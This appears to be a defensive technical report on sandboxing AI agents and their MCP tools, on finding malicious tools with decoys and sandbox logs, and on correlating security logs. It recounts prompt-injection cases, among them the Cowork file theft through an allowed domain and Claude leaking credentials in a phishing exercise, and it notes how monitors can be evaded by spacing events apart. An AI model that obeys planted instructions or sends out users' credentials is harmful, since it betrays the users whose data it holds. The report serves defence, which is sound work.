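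AgentBound added 89–321 ms to the start-up of five test servers on a Mac and 181–433 ms on a Linux machine, not counting the time to download their packages. File reads, file writes, web requests and environment variable lookups took an average of 0.6 ms longer on the Mac and 0.29 ms longer on Linux. A server usually starts once and then handles many calls, and both delays are small compared with the time the model takes to respond.

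### Anthropic's three designs

In its May 2026 account, Anthropic describes a different sandbox for each of three products. The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last only for the session. That code cannot reach the user's computer, so it also can't work on the files stored there.

Claude Code needs access to a developer's files and commands, so it runs on the developer's computer. It originally asked for approval before writing files, running commands or using the network, and users paid less attention as the requests accumulated. Anthropic then added a process sandbox based on Seatbelt and bubblewrap. Inside it, the agent can read files and write to the project folder, but it has no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84% because the agent no longer had to ask about most actions within these limits, but this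 figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

Commands can also run outside the sandbox by design. A process outside it decides whether to confine each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that planted instructions or a careless approval could let a command run unconfined.

Claude Cowork is for people who may not be able to judge whether a command is safe, so Anthropic chose a barrier that doesn't depend on their approval. The first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with access only to the user's chosen workspace and a settings folder. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still confines the code the agent runs. However, the virtual machine also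 hides that code's activity from the computer's own security software.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers outside the virtual machine, because they were harder to audit inside it and could break when it was updated. Some also needed to communicate with other programs on the computer, such as databases. Anthropic treats local MCP servers like any other software a user chooses to install, and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

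This is a significant gap for malicious tools, because a local server that steals private keys would run outside the barrier with the user's permissions. A defender could confine the server separately with a system like AgentBound. Wang and Zheng suggest going further by running each tool call in its own restricted process. Neither approach would protect a database that the server legitimately needs to use.

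In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts, which illustrates why a sandbox's limits need to hold no matter who gives the instructions. Anthropic concludes that the only reliable defence was to keep the credentials file out of reach or block the upload. The sandboxes of claude.ai and Claude Cowork would not normally contain the file. Claude Code's sandbox would let the agent read it but would block the upload unless someone had allowed the connection.

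### Comparing finished products

Few tests compare finished sandboxes, and some come from people who make one of the products. In September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reported tests of four sandboxes, two of which TNG had developed, against six types of attack. The test project contained a file full of access keys. No sandbox blocked every attack, but all were better than none. Andronchik and Lokhmakov's study seems more independent, but it compares the barriers and their upkeep, not how well each product stops a hijacked agent from sending out data.

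Prasakis compared SideKernel with four similar products on 23 tests of convenience, such as sharing files and keeping settings. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. Prasakis wrote SideKernel and chose the tests, so the tie for first place is weak evidence. SideKernel was also the only product that could not limit outgoing traffic to hosts chosen by the user, which matters for security.

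Convenience affects security because a sandbox protects only people who use it. In Prasakis's survey, 26 of 68 coding-agent users ran their agents in a sandbox, and 35 had never done so. Prasakis recruited through personal and university contacts, and a third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use may be lower among coding-agent users in general.

### Permission to contact a service

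Files can leave a sandbox even when the barrier and the proxy both work as designed. Anthropic learned of one such case in Claude Cowork from an outside report. The theft had four steps:

1. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. Claude followed the instructions and read other files in the workspace.
3. It sent those files to Anthropic's file storage service, using the attacker's key.
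4. The proxy checked the destination, api.anthropic.com, and let the request through. The files arrived in the attacker's account.

The address was on the approved list because Claude Cowork cannot work without it, but it also accepted uploads to any customer's account. Anthropic had thought of the list as a set of safe destinations. It now calls each entry a "capability grant", because permission to contact a service allows everything the service can do.

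Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that decrypts and inspects requests to api.anthropic.com. The proxy forwards only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine for the session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request settings that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The check has to happen in the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot tell Claude Cowork's requests apart from those of any other customer.

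This fix works for one service, so other entries on an approved list need their own checks. Maiti's research and development agents, for example, can contact GitHub, which accepts uploads as well as downloads. SideKernel's network switch blocks all outside traffic except to api.anthropic.com, the address the attacker used against Claude Cowork.

Checking which account a tool uses would not have stopped the altered postmark-mcp tool, which sent hidden copies of messages through the correct service with the user's own credentials. A proxy could have stopped the copies only by reading each outgoing message and rejecting any recipient that the agent had not named in its tool call.

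## How does running a tool in a sandbox help detect malice?

A sandbox can record what a tool tries to do as well as limit what it does. Before approving a tool, defenders can run it in a sandbox on invented data and record the files it opens, the programs it starts and the addresses it contacts. During daily use, they can log each request the sandbox blocks and compare it with the tool's stated purpose.

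Anthropic recommends using fake data to test any remote tool that its staff have not reviewed. Such a test reveals more about a local tool, because the sandbox can record what the tool's code does.

### A currency converter that requests too much

In an invented example, a local MCP server offers a tool that converts currencies. To do this, it needs its settings file and a connection to an exchange-rate service. A defender runs it in a sandbox that allows only those two things and has it convert 100 euros to dollars. The sandbox records four requests:

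| Request | Needed to convert currencies? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open the tool's settings file | Yes | Allowed |
| Connect to the exchange-rate service | Yes | Allowed |
| Open the user's cloud-credentials file | No | Refused |
| Connect to an unfamiliar host | No | Refused |

The tool still returns the right number of dollars, so the log of tool calls looks normal.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case, in which a calculator secretly gave an attacker control of the user's computer. The calculator was an agent skill, a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The scripts run with the user's permissions, as a local MCP server does, so tests of skills are also informative about tools.

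A refused request can be stronger evidence of malice than an unusual request that the sandbox permits. Suppose the converter normally sends 300 bytes to the exchange-rate service and one day sends 3,000. That is unusual, but the user may have converted a long list of prices. A long list would not explain an attempt to read the cloud credentials file, which the sandbox refuses, because converting prices does not require credentials. The defender can use a refusal as evidence even on the tool's first run, without a record of past behaviour, and the refusal also keeps the tool from reading the file.

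The two refusals are more worrying together, because reading credentials and then contacting an unfamiliar host are the usual steps of a theft.

### Refusals with harmless causes

How much a refusal tells the defender depends on the rule that caused it. If the defender forgot to allow a folder for temporary files, every conversion might produce a refusal. Bugs and updates can also cause refusals. For example, the converter's developers might have added a software library that looks for cloud credentials whenever it starts, or the exchange-rate service might have moved to a new address.

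The defender can check for such causes by running the previous release through the same test. If only the new release requests the credentials file, the defender can look for the change in its code. The defender can also confirm that normal work causes no refusals. When Huang and colleagues tested whether tools would return planted credentials, they also ran a harmless call in the same sandbox and required it to succeed without a refusal.

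Some sandboxes block access without returning an explicit denial. If the sandbox hides the credentials file, the converter gets a "no such file" error, which harmless programs also get when they look for optional settings. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish an explicit denial from an empty response, which does not identify the blocked request. A system-call record would still contain the file's name.

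### Test runs before approval

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a program that starts an MCP server in a container and sends its tools hostile arguments, such as shell commands and paths outside the permitted folder. Meanwhile, eBPF programs record system calls, file use and network connections.

In the trial, sandbox testing flagged all nine deliberately vulnerable servers. A code scan flagged only two, because it could not analyse JavaScript. But the trial included no harmless servers, and five servers with different flaws received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100. The score may mostly reflect what any such server does when it starts.

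Liu and colleagues ran a much larger test on skills. They scanned 98,380 skills for suspicious code and instructions, which left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in a container with fake access keys and recorded its network traffic, system calls and file changes. They invoked each one three to five times with different inputs, under a 60-second time limit.

After a scan had narrowed down which skills to test, the test runs produced warning signs for 762 of them. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in five, so most of the warnings were false. Most of the other skills were harmless tools with security functions, such as password managers.

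The runs also missed attacks, so a clean run does not show how a tool will act under other conditions. The researchers reviewed 413 of the candidates they had not confirmed and found that 93.2% contained triggers the test had not activated. Another 1.9% were malicious skills that needed several sessions to carry out their attack. If the sample is typical, the full set of candidates included about 80 such skills, half as many as the test confirmed.

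Preparing the sandbox more carefully can trigger more of a tool's hidden behaviour. The system in *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) creates the files, mock credentials and saved state that a suspicious part of a skill seems to need. It also simulates outside applications, for example with a fake Gmail command.

### Decoy files and credentials

A decoy is a file, credential or account that no legitimate task should touch. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits the security researcher Lance Spitzner with formalising the idea under the name "honeytoken". The term covers fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials.

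To test the converter, the defender could put a fake cloud-credentials file containing a unique key where the real file would normally be, and let the tool open it in the sandbox. If the tool only opens the file, the reason could be a library's routine search. If the key then appears in outgoing traffic, a harmless explanation is much less likely. A later attempt to log in with the key would show that it was stolen, even if no other record shows the theft.

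Some decoys send an alert over the network when someone opens them. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) points out that the alert fails if the reader is offline or a service strips out the active content, as typically happens when people give documents to a language model.

Decoys also must not interfere with real work. The design in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) keeps real credentials in the software that runs the tools and puts decoys in the text the model reads, so a decoy in the model's output indicates a leak. The design does not cover credentials inside tool-call arguments, which is a serious gap for agents that act mainly through tools.

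Decoys can also be plain text. After Anthropic's phishing exercise, staff shared the hostile prompt on Slack, then realised that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a unique string to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Decoys matched to the tool's job

*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) fits the decoys to each skill. It first works out what the skill needs for its advertised task, then searches the skill's code for behaviour that might exceed this. For each suspicion, it creates the smallest decoy that could trigger the behaviour and runs the same task four times, once for each combination of with or without the skill and with or without the decoy. Any effect that also occurs without the skill must come from the task or the agent.

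According to its files, one skill deleted temporary files only after the user confirmed. The system put decoy files in the folder and did not confirm the deletion, but the skill deleted them anyway. When the same task ran without the skill, the decoy files were not deleted. A reviewer that read only the skill's files had accepted the description as accurate.

On two collections of harmful and harmless skills, the system had an average F1 of 96.3% and a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Without decoys, F1 fell to 85.5%. Test runs not guided by the skill's code detected only 2–8% of harmful skills across three collections, because ordinary tasks rarely triggered the hidden behaviour. The full method took about two minutes per skill on one collection.

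### Attempted and completed actions

Li and colleagues require evidence of a completed effect, such as a deleted file, that the skill caused and its job did not need, so contact with a decoy is not enough to prove malice. When they removed the step that checks for such an effect, the average false-positive rate rose to 34%. This seems to count against treating refused requests as strong evidence. But the step also checks that the effect occurred only with the skill and that the skill's code explains it, so the experiment does not show how much of the rise came from counting attempts.

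Counting only completed effects also has a drawback in daily use, where the sandbox is meant to prevent them. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) counts blocked actions too, at a reduced weight. In the paper's sandbox, a Claude model carries out a skill's safe steps, skips the dangerous ones and writes down what it skipped. A serious action scores 100 if the records show that it happened. If the skill's files contain the dangerous instruction but the sandbox run blocked it, the action scores 85. A claim with no source in the skill's files scores at most 25. The researchers have not tested how much their results depend on these weights.

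These blocked actions are weaker evidence than the converter's refused requests. A refusal from the kernel or a proxy shows that a program made the request, but the model's statement that it declined to send credentials does not show that any code tried to send them.

Truong-Le and colleagues tested what the sandbox records add by giving the same reviewing models different evidence about 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills:

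| Evidence | Recall | Harmless skills flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill's own files | 0.68 | 21 of 60 | 0.70 |
| Files and sandbox records | 0.79 | 5 of 60 | 0.85 |
| Files, sandbox records and code-scanner findings | 0.85 | 5 of 60 | 0.89 |

This is good evidence that test runs help, because the rows differ only in the evidence used. The test included only 60 harmless skills, so the actual false-positive rate for the last two rows could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 18%. Each skill also ran in the sandbox only once, and another run might have produced different records.

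One of the five false alarms was a research tool whose setup downloads and runs a script from its supplier, and which sends an access key to the service it needs. The sandbox evidence scored 27.5, below the threshold of 35, but the reviewing models incorrectly treated the normal setup and login as an attack and classified the tool as malicious, with a score of 92.

### How MCP-SandboxScan follows marked data

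Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, look for a different problem. Their system, which they call SandScope in the text, checks whether private or outside data can reach the model through a tool's responses. It does not assume that the tool is malicious. In their main scenario, hostile text in a web page or software project leads an agent to call an honest tool, which then returns an access key "for debugging". SandScope works in five steps:

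1. It puts unique marker strings in environment variables, in files and in tool-call arguments.
2. It starts the server, completes the opening exchange of MCP messages and requests the list of tools.
3. It selects tools that are likely to read or list information, and avoids those whose names or descriptions suggest deleting, writing or running things. It fills text arguments with markers and path arguments with the location of a marked file.
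4. It records the server's messages and extracts the text that an agent would probably pass to its model.
5. It searches this text for the markers, including partial copies and copies in simple encodings such as base64.

If an error message from the converter contained a marked environment variable, SandScope would report a flow from the environment to the model. If the converter instead sent the variable to an unfamiliar host and returned only the correct dollar amount, there would be no such flow, though SandScope can record the connection separately when a network monitor is running. Encrypting, compressing or summarising the data would also hide a marker.

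SandScope can run tools compiled to WebAssembly inside a sandbox, but it starts ordinary MCP servers without confining them. Tan and colleagues advise running untrusted servers in a separate sandbox.

In a test on 30 small programs in four programming languages, SandScope detected 16 of the 18 with a risky flow or network signal and flagged none of the 12 harmless ones. The two it missed were built to imitate malware contacting its controller, and their output contained no sign of the connection. Because the test included only 12 harmless programs, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 22%.

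Real servers were much harder to test. Of 100 popular MCP projects, SandScope completed a first scan of 35, and most of the rest failed to build or start. In a deeper test of those 35, it ran 33 and found 60 flows in 12 of them. In one project, a tool returned a marked environment variable, which in real use could be an access key. In another, an error message only repeated an invented project name from the tool call, so the 12 projects are not necessarily all vulnerable.

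SandScope also compared network activity with the tools' descriptions. Four of the 33 projects showed signs of network use that their descriptions did not suggest. In one, a desktop-configuration tool repeatedly tried to connect to a host that supports web browsers, and the sandbox refused the attempts. Tan and colleagues treat this as a case of an incomplete description, not as an attack.

### Confirming suspected flaws by running them

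A sandbox can also test suspicions that come from reading code. In *Agent Smith in Action* (November 2026), Zha, Li and colleagues did this for a sample of MCP servers. Their system, SCAN-MCP, looks for flaws that a remote user could exploit and assumes the servers themselves are not malicious.

The researchers collected 17,972 project records from GitHub and four MCP marketplaces between April and July 2025. They removed records with broken links or no way to start a server, then servers without tools, then duplicates. This left 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. SCAN-MCP could not match 9,654 of the tools to their code, so it excluded them.

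For the rest, language models read the code and suggested possible flaws in single tools or in chains of tools. In one chain, a server's command tool rejects dangerous commands, but an attacker can use the server's file tool to write a script containing them and then have the command tool run the script. Each reported finding includes a sketch of the attack and an observable effect, such as a new file.

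SCAN-MCP reported 27,123 findings, including 8,422 chains. Analysts ran only the findings from a random sample of 100 servers, which they balanced by marketplace and programming language. They tried each attack in an isolated virtual machine and confirmed it only if the predicted effect occurred:

| Type of finding | Tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Single tool | 130 | 105 (81%) |
| Chain of tools | 20 | 19 (95%) |
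| Total | 150 | 124 (83%) |

For the 19 confirmed chains, the researchers also ran the last tool alone, and the effect never occurred. This supports their claim that the combination of tools caused the harm. Some of the 26 unconfirmed findings may still be real, because certain attacks needed a login or storage service that the analysts did not have.

Applying the 83% to all 27,123 findings would give an unreliable estimate of about 22,400 real flaws. Servers with at least 50 tools produced 31% of all reported chains, but none of the 20 chains that the analysts tested came from such a server.

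### Isolation and visibility

A strong sandbox can hide the evidence defenders want. Many companies use endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software that monitors programs, files and connections on each computer. Companies considering Claude Cowork asked Anthropic why their EDR could not monitor activity inside the product's virtual machine, which EDR treats as a single program. Anthropic explained that the barrier confining the agent also blocks EDR.

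If the converter ran in such a virtual machine, its search for the credentials file would fail inside the machine's own kernel, and the EDR would record nothing. A proxy outside the machine could still log the refused connection to the unfamiliar host. The defender would then have evidence only of the connection, which is less alarming than the file search because a new address may be the result of an update.

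Defenders can recover some visibility in three ways:

| Source | What it can record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor inside the sandbox | Programs, files and connections, as the activity happens | A tool that gains administrator rights could switch it off or falsify its records |
| The sandbox's own records | Refused requests, and traffic that crosses the barrier | It may miss activity that stays inside |
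| Logs exported later | The events that the product's developers chose to log | They may arrive after the theft |

Anthropic currently offers exported logs, and it acknowledges that retrieving records after the fact is not the same as live monitoring.

The sandbox's own records seem the best starting point for live alerts because they can stay out of the tool's reach. For example, the test sandbox in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) intercepts and logs the web requests that MCP servers send to outside services. A sensor inside the sandbox can add file activity, provided it sends each entry out of the sandbox immediately.

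Claude Cowork's local MCP servers run outside the virtual machine, so the company's EDR can watch them, but the virtual machine does not confine them. Running them in a container is a possible compromise, because a recorder on the computer can still log their system calls.

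## How are tool logs combined with other security records?

An attack that begins in a tool can continue on systems where the agent isn't running. If a tool steals an access key and the attacker logs in with it from another country, neither the gateway nor the user's laptop records the login. To follow such an attack, defenders collect logs from all these systems in one place, usually a SIEM (security information and event management system), and look for related entries.

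### One theft in four logs

In an invented example, a user asks an agent for a chart of last month's sales. The agent calls "make_chart", a tool on a local MCP server whose code an attacker has altered. The altered code also reads the access key from the user's cloud-credentials file and sends it to the attacker. About 90 minutes later, the attacker uses the key to log in to the company's cloud service and copies the customer table.

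| Time | Log | Entry | Link to the previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Gateway | Session 73: make_chart called with "sales.csv"; response "chart saved" | |
| 09:14:03 | Operating system, laptop 20 | Process 5210, started by the agent in session 73, opened sales.csv and the cloud-credentials file, then connected to an unfamiliar host | Session identifier, process descent, host and time |
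| 10:40:10 | Cloud logins | Key K7 logged in to the account "sales-reports" from a new country and opened cloud session C-91 | Credential |
| 10:52:00 | Storage audit | Cloud session C-91, account "sales-reports", read 48,000 rows of the customer table | Account and cloud session identifier |

Each entry could have an innocent explanation, since software libraries often look for cloud credentials when they start, people travel, and a monthly report may need the whole customer table. The sequence is much harder to explain. TraceAegis checks the order of tool calls, so it would find nothing wrong with this session, which contains a single ordinary call.

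Process descent is strong evidence of a link between records. A match in time is weaker because it could be a coincidence, but the defender still needs it here. A local MCP server can run all day and answer many calls, so process descent alone doesn't show which call was responsible. To link records through the key, the defender also needs an inventory of which keys are stored where. None of the four logs contains this information, and the operating-system entry names only the credentials file, not the key inside it.

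### Shared accounts and wrong clocks

Suppose 20 agents on 20 laptops share the sales-reports account and key K7. The cloud log shows that someone used K7, but not which laptop's copy leaked. If software on three of the laptops opened the credentials file that morning, the defender has three laptops to investigate first.

Sharing a credential also hides unusual volumes. If one agent reads an average of 2,000 rows an hour with a standard deviation of 500, a theft of 5,000 extra rows in an hour puts it 10 standard deviations above its average. For 20 such agents working independently, the combined standard deviation is √20 × 500, or about 2,236 rows. The same theft then puts the total only about 2.2 standard deviations above its average, so a limit of three standard deviations would miss it. Responding is also harder, because revoking K7 stops all 20 agents. Giving each agent its own short-lived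 credential avoids these problems.

Wrong clocks can reverse the recorded order of events. Suppose the attacker's software steals a key from a laptop and uses it to log in to a cloud service 20 seconds later, but the laptop's clock is two minutes fast. The laptop dates the theft 09:16:03 and the cloud service dates the login 09:14:23, so the key appears to have been used before it was stolen. A rule that looks for a file read followed by a login finds no match. The defender could accept the two events in either order within five minutes, but a wider window also matches more unrelated events. Keeping computers' clocks synchronised helps, as does storing the time each entry reached the SIEM alongside its own timestamp.

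The effect of missing links is easier to measure in a simulation, where the researcher knows which events belong to each attack. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026) simulates a company with 200 employees and 35 kinds of log, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The simulation covers 26 types of attack, including stolen accounts, misused privileges and data theft, but it does not include AI agents. One detector adds up suspicious signals about each person, device or service. Without the inventory of which employee owns which device, its false alarms rose from 31 to 51 a day, because evidence about one person was split between the person and the device. In a separate test, randomly removing 30% of the fields that link events raised false alarms from 31 to 38 a day. Recall barely changed in either test.

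Late entries had little effect on the detector's recall. With realistic delivery delays and 2% of events lost, recall fell from 62% to 58%, and Canale attributes most of that drop to the missing events. This test delayed the entries but kept their timestamps correct, so it doesn't show how well the detector works when clocks are wrong.

### Three weak signals

Suppose each case consists of an agent session and the cloud activity linked to it, and one case in 1,000 is an attack. Three signals are available: a tool reads a credentials file, someone uses a key to log in from a new place, and an account reads an unusual amount of data. Each signal fires in 60% of attacks and 2% of harmless cases.

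Each signal is 30 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless case (0.6 / 0.02), so each one that fires multiplies the odds of an attack by 30. The odds start at 1 to 999. One signal raises them to 30 to 999, a chance of 30 / 1,029, or about 3%. Three independent signals raise them to 27,000 to 999, a chance of about 96%.

In a million cases, of which 1,000 are attacks, different rules for raising an alert would give these results:

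| Alert when | Attacks flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen signal fires | 600 | 19,980 | 3% |
| At least two signals fire | 648 | 1,183 | 35% |
| All three signals fire | 216 | 8 | 96% |

Requiring all three signals misses 78% of the attacks. Requiring any two seems a better compromise, since it catches slightly more attacks than a single signal does and raises about one-seventeenth as many false alarms.

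### Signals that share a cause

The 96% figure holds only if the signals are independent, but real signals often share a cause. An employee on a business trip may log in from a new country, set up a laptop whose software searches for credentials, and download a lot of data to work offline. Suppose one in ten of the first signal's false alarms comes from such a trip, and each trip sets off all three signals. About 2,000 harmless cases would then have all three signals, instead of 8, and the chance of an attack would fall from 96% to about 10%. If the three signals were rules that always fired on the same log entry, the second and third would add no information, and the chance would stay at 3%.

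Canale compared several ways of combining signals. In the basic method, each person, device or service has a risk score r between 0 and 1. When a signal with weight w arrives, the new score is:

r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

The formula for combining signals treats them as independent, so two signals with weights of 0.4 and 0.5 give a combined score of 1 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.7, which is enough for an alert. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, this method detected only 10% of attacks. The detection rate rose to 18% when signals counted as corroboration only if they came from separate detectors.

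Giving less weight to rules that fire often worked much better and found 49%. A rule with a score of s that fires f times a day has a weight of s / (1 + f/10). For example, a rule with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.4 if it fires ten times a day and 0.07 if it fires 100 times.

The risk score halves every six hours. In the staged theft, a signal from the credentials file would keep about 85% of its weight until the login 86 minutes later. If the attacker waited two days, less than 1% would remain. A longer half-life would help, but when Canale increased it from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day. It may be better to keep a separate list of serious events, such as a tool reading a key, and check it whenever someone uses that key.

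### SIEM rules

A SIEM rule describes a pattern across logs. For the staged theft, a rule could require three events:

1. A process started by an agent opens a credentials file.
2. Within 24 hours, a key from that file logs in from a country that the account has not used in the past 30 days.
3. Within an hour of the login, the account reads more than 10,000 rows.

Besides logs, the rule needs lookup tables, such as the inventory of keys and a list of each account's usual countries. Canale's simulated SIEM uses similar tables. One of its rules flags emergency access by an engineer when no one has reported an incident in the previous hour. Other rules count events, such as five refused requests in ten minutes.

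These rules caught 69% of the simulated attacks but raised 4,310 false alarms a day. Canale then added exceptions for rules that kept firing on harmless activity, as security teams normally do, which cut false alarms to 62 a day but lowered the share of attacks caught to 60%. Combining the tuned rules with behavioural baselines, through a graph of linked people, devices and services, caught 71% with 19 false alarms a day.

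Canale tuned the rules on 16 types of attack and wrote the other ten types afterwards. The tuned rules' recall was 85% on the familiar types and 22% on the new ones. The graph method's recall fell from 97% to 30%, so joining logs did not solve the problem of unfamiliar attacks. The rule for the staged theft has the same weakness. It would miss an attacker who sent the customer table out through the tool itself and never logged in.

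### ATT&CK and ATLAS labels

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains two public catalogues of attackers' methods. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. Both group techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data.

In the staged theft, the altered tool falls under the ATLAS label "AI Supply Chain Compromise". The ATT&CK labels would be "Unsecured Credentials" for reading the key, "Valid Accounts" for the login and "Data from Cloud Storage" for copying the table. If the attacker had instead hijacked the agent with planted text, the first label would be ATLAS's "LLM Prompt Injection".

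The labels let a SIEM combine alerts from different products. A rule can look for one account with alerts for credential access, then a login, then data collection, without listing every product's alert names. But a label describes what an action would be if it were malicious, so a library that reads a credentials file while starting up could receive the same "Unsecured Credentials" label as an attacker who reads the file to steal its contents.

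Security teams also use the labels to find gaps in their detection, which can give them a false sense of safety. The attacks in Canale's simulation use 20 ATT&CK techniques. Simple signatures, which check one event at a time, detected at least one example of 16 of them, compared with 17 for the best methods. But the signatures raised 4,640 false alarms a day, and they found no attacks when limited to ten false alarms a day.

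Automatic labelling can also be wrong. In *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) examined reports by OCR-APT, an earlier system that uses a language model to explain suspicious activity stage by stage. On one test computer, the reports placed only 3 of 16 known traces of the attack in the correct stage. They also described routine use of "vmstat", a standard program for viewing memory and processor use, as an attacker exploring the system. The language model had no record of what was normal on that computer. Zheng, He and colleagues built a system that supplies this baseline and stores earlier findings. They report that it recovers more traces and assigns them to stages more accurately.

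### Provenance graphs

Investigators can also join records in a provenance graph, whose nodes are processes, files and network addresses. In the staged theft, an investigator could start from the connection to the unfamiliar host and trace it back to process 5210, then to the credentials file that the process read and the agent that started the process.

The graph does not contain the user's request for a chart, so it can't show that the credentials file was unrelated to the task. In the tests on agents' memory files, provenance records traced each change to the agent but did not distinguish attacks from ordinary updates.

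### A graph that includes the agent's messages

AScope, a system that Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems*, adds agents, their messages and their tool requests to a provenance graph. AgentSight links a model's responses to system events in a similar way, but AScope also follows requests from one agent to another. It works in five steps:

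1. It collects two sets of records: messages and tool requests from the agents' software, and process, file and network events from the kernel.
2. It lines the records up by time and gives each agent, process, file or address the same name throughout. Each event becomes a link with a layer, a subject, a relation, an object and a time. For example, an agent starts a process, or a process reads a file.
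3. A language model marks sensitive items in the text, such as passwords, personal data and commands. AScope scores each item by its type and by clues such as a sensitive file path.
4. It traces chains of events that depend on each other and gives each chain a risk score.
5. A supervisor, which is another language model, reads the riskiest chains and decides whether each is an attack.

The risk w of an event depends on the sensitive items involved, the type of operation and whether the destination is trusted. A chain's score is the sum of γ^(T − t) × w over its events, where t is the time of each event, T is the time of the last one and γ is at most 1. If γ were 0.5 per hour, an event 90 minutes before the end of the chain would keep about 35% of its risk. A patient attacker could therefore lower the score by spacing events out, as they could with the six-hour half-life in Canale's detector.

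The supervisor checks whether the chain fits the user's request, whether sensitive data is going to an untrusted destination, and whether an agent or process is gaining rights it should not have. In the staged theft, the chain from the agent through process 5210 to the unfamiliar host should fail the first two checks. The chain would end at that host because the graph has no links for cloud accounts or logins.

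### How well the cross-layer graph worked

Cai and colleagues built ten attack scenarios with several cooperating agents. In one, hidden instructions on a web page lead the agents to write a script, read a private key and send it to an outside address. Each scenario produced about 2,000 log entries. The researchers marked the malicious nodes and the complete attack paths by hand, then counted how many AScope found:

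| Target | Found | Missed | Falsely reported | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious nodes | 55 | 17 | 2 | 96.5% | 76.4% | 85.3% |
| Complete attack paths | 13 | 10 | 3 | 81.3% | 56.5% | 66.7% |

Finding a whole path is harder because one wrong or missing step can make the match fail. AScope also sometimes merged several paths that met at the same node.

They then removed parts of the system. The F1 for nodes fell from 85.3% to 21.9% without the graph, to 62.0% without the step that marks sensitive items, and to 78.3% without the supervisor's analysis. The connections between events therefore contributed far more than the supervisor's final judgement. This is good evidence that a language model struggles to find an attack in a raw list of log entries, even with the same instructions about what to look for.

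The test has only ten scenarios, too few to show how AScope would perform in daily use. All ten contain an attack, so the test doesn't measure how often AScope would flag a harmless session. The same researchers designed the system, the attacks and the labels.

A larger test used 645 recorded runs from AgentDojo, which have no operating-system records, so AScope had only the agents' messages and tool calls to work from. Without the system records, it had no advantage over the monitor AlignmentCheck. Both caught 284 of the 288 runs in which the attack succeeded, but AScope also flagged 22.7% of the 357 runs in which the attack failed, compared with 9.8% for AlignmentCheck.

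AScope is also slow. Building the graph took about 16 milliseconds per scenario, but the language models took from 52 seconds to more than three minutes in total. A tool can steal a key in much less time, so AScope suits investigation and later containment better than blocking.

### Thefts that appear in one log

Linked logs help most when an attack crosses several layers of a company's systems. To measure this, Canale kept the same signals but stopped suspicion from spreading between linked people, devices and services. At ten false alarms a day, recall fell from 81% to 62% for attacks that crossed two or more layers, and from 66% to 63% for attacks within one layer.

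Suspicion normally spreads through the graph by adding 40% of a signal's weight to each neighbour. It does not spread through nodes with more than 150 neighbours, because a popular service would otherwise connect almost everyone. An account shared by hundreds of agents could exceed that limit, and suspicion would then stop spreading between those agents through the account.

Some thefts in the simulation left only one clue, a high volume in a single log. The attacker could read a whole database table, scan another type of table from end to end, or copy unusually large amounts of data between sites. None of the detectors that kept false alarms low found any of the 39 cases.

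Canale then added volume baselines. For the database logs, the baseline compares the number of rows an account reads from a table with that account's earlier reads of the same table at the same hour of day. For copies between sites, it does the same with the number of bytes in each type of transfer. The results were:

| Type of theft | Cases | Found with hourly baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Reading whole database tables | 15 | 14 |
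| Scanning a table from end to end | 10 | 8 |
| Copying between sites | 14 | 7 |
| Total | 39 | 29 |

The new baselines added no false alarms. The hour matters because backups copy large amounts of data every night. Baselines that ignored the hour found 24 thefts, including only 2 of the 14 copies between sites, and all their false alarms came from backups.

The hourly baselines alone found 11 of the 14 copies between sites, but combining signals reduced this to 7 because the full system waited for a second signal when the increase was moderate. A theft visible in one log may never produce a second signal, so a very unusual volume should be able to raise an alert by itself.

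The result of 29 out of 39 probably overstates how well the baselines would detect new thefts, because Canale wrote them after seeing which attacks the system had missed. In a second set of simulations, which included late data and changes in normal work, the baselines found 17 of 27 thefts. A real company would also have gaps in its logs, whereas the simulation recorded every layer.

### Detectors on real company data

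Canale's methods did much worse on real logs. One test used 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US research centre, including 169 cases of activity by a team hired to imitate attackers. Even with up to 100 false alarms allowed a day, only one alert was correct, and it covered 19 of the 169 cases. These records came from a single source, so the methods had little to join.

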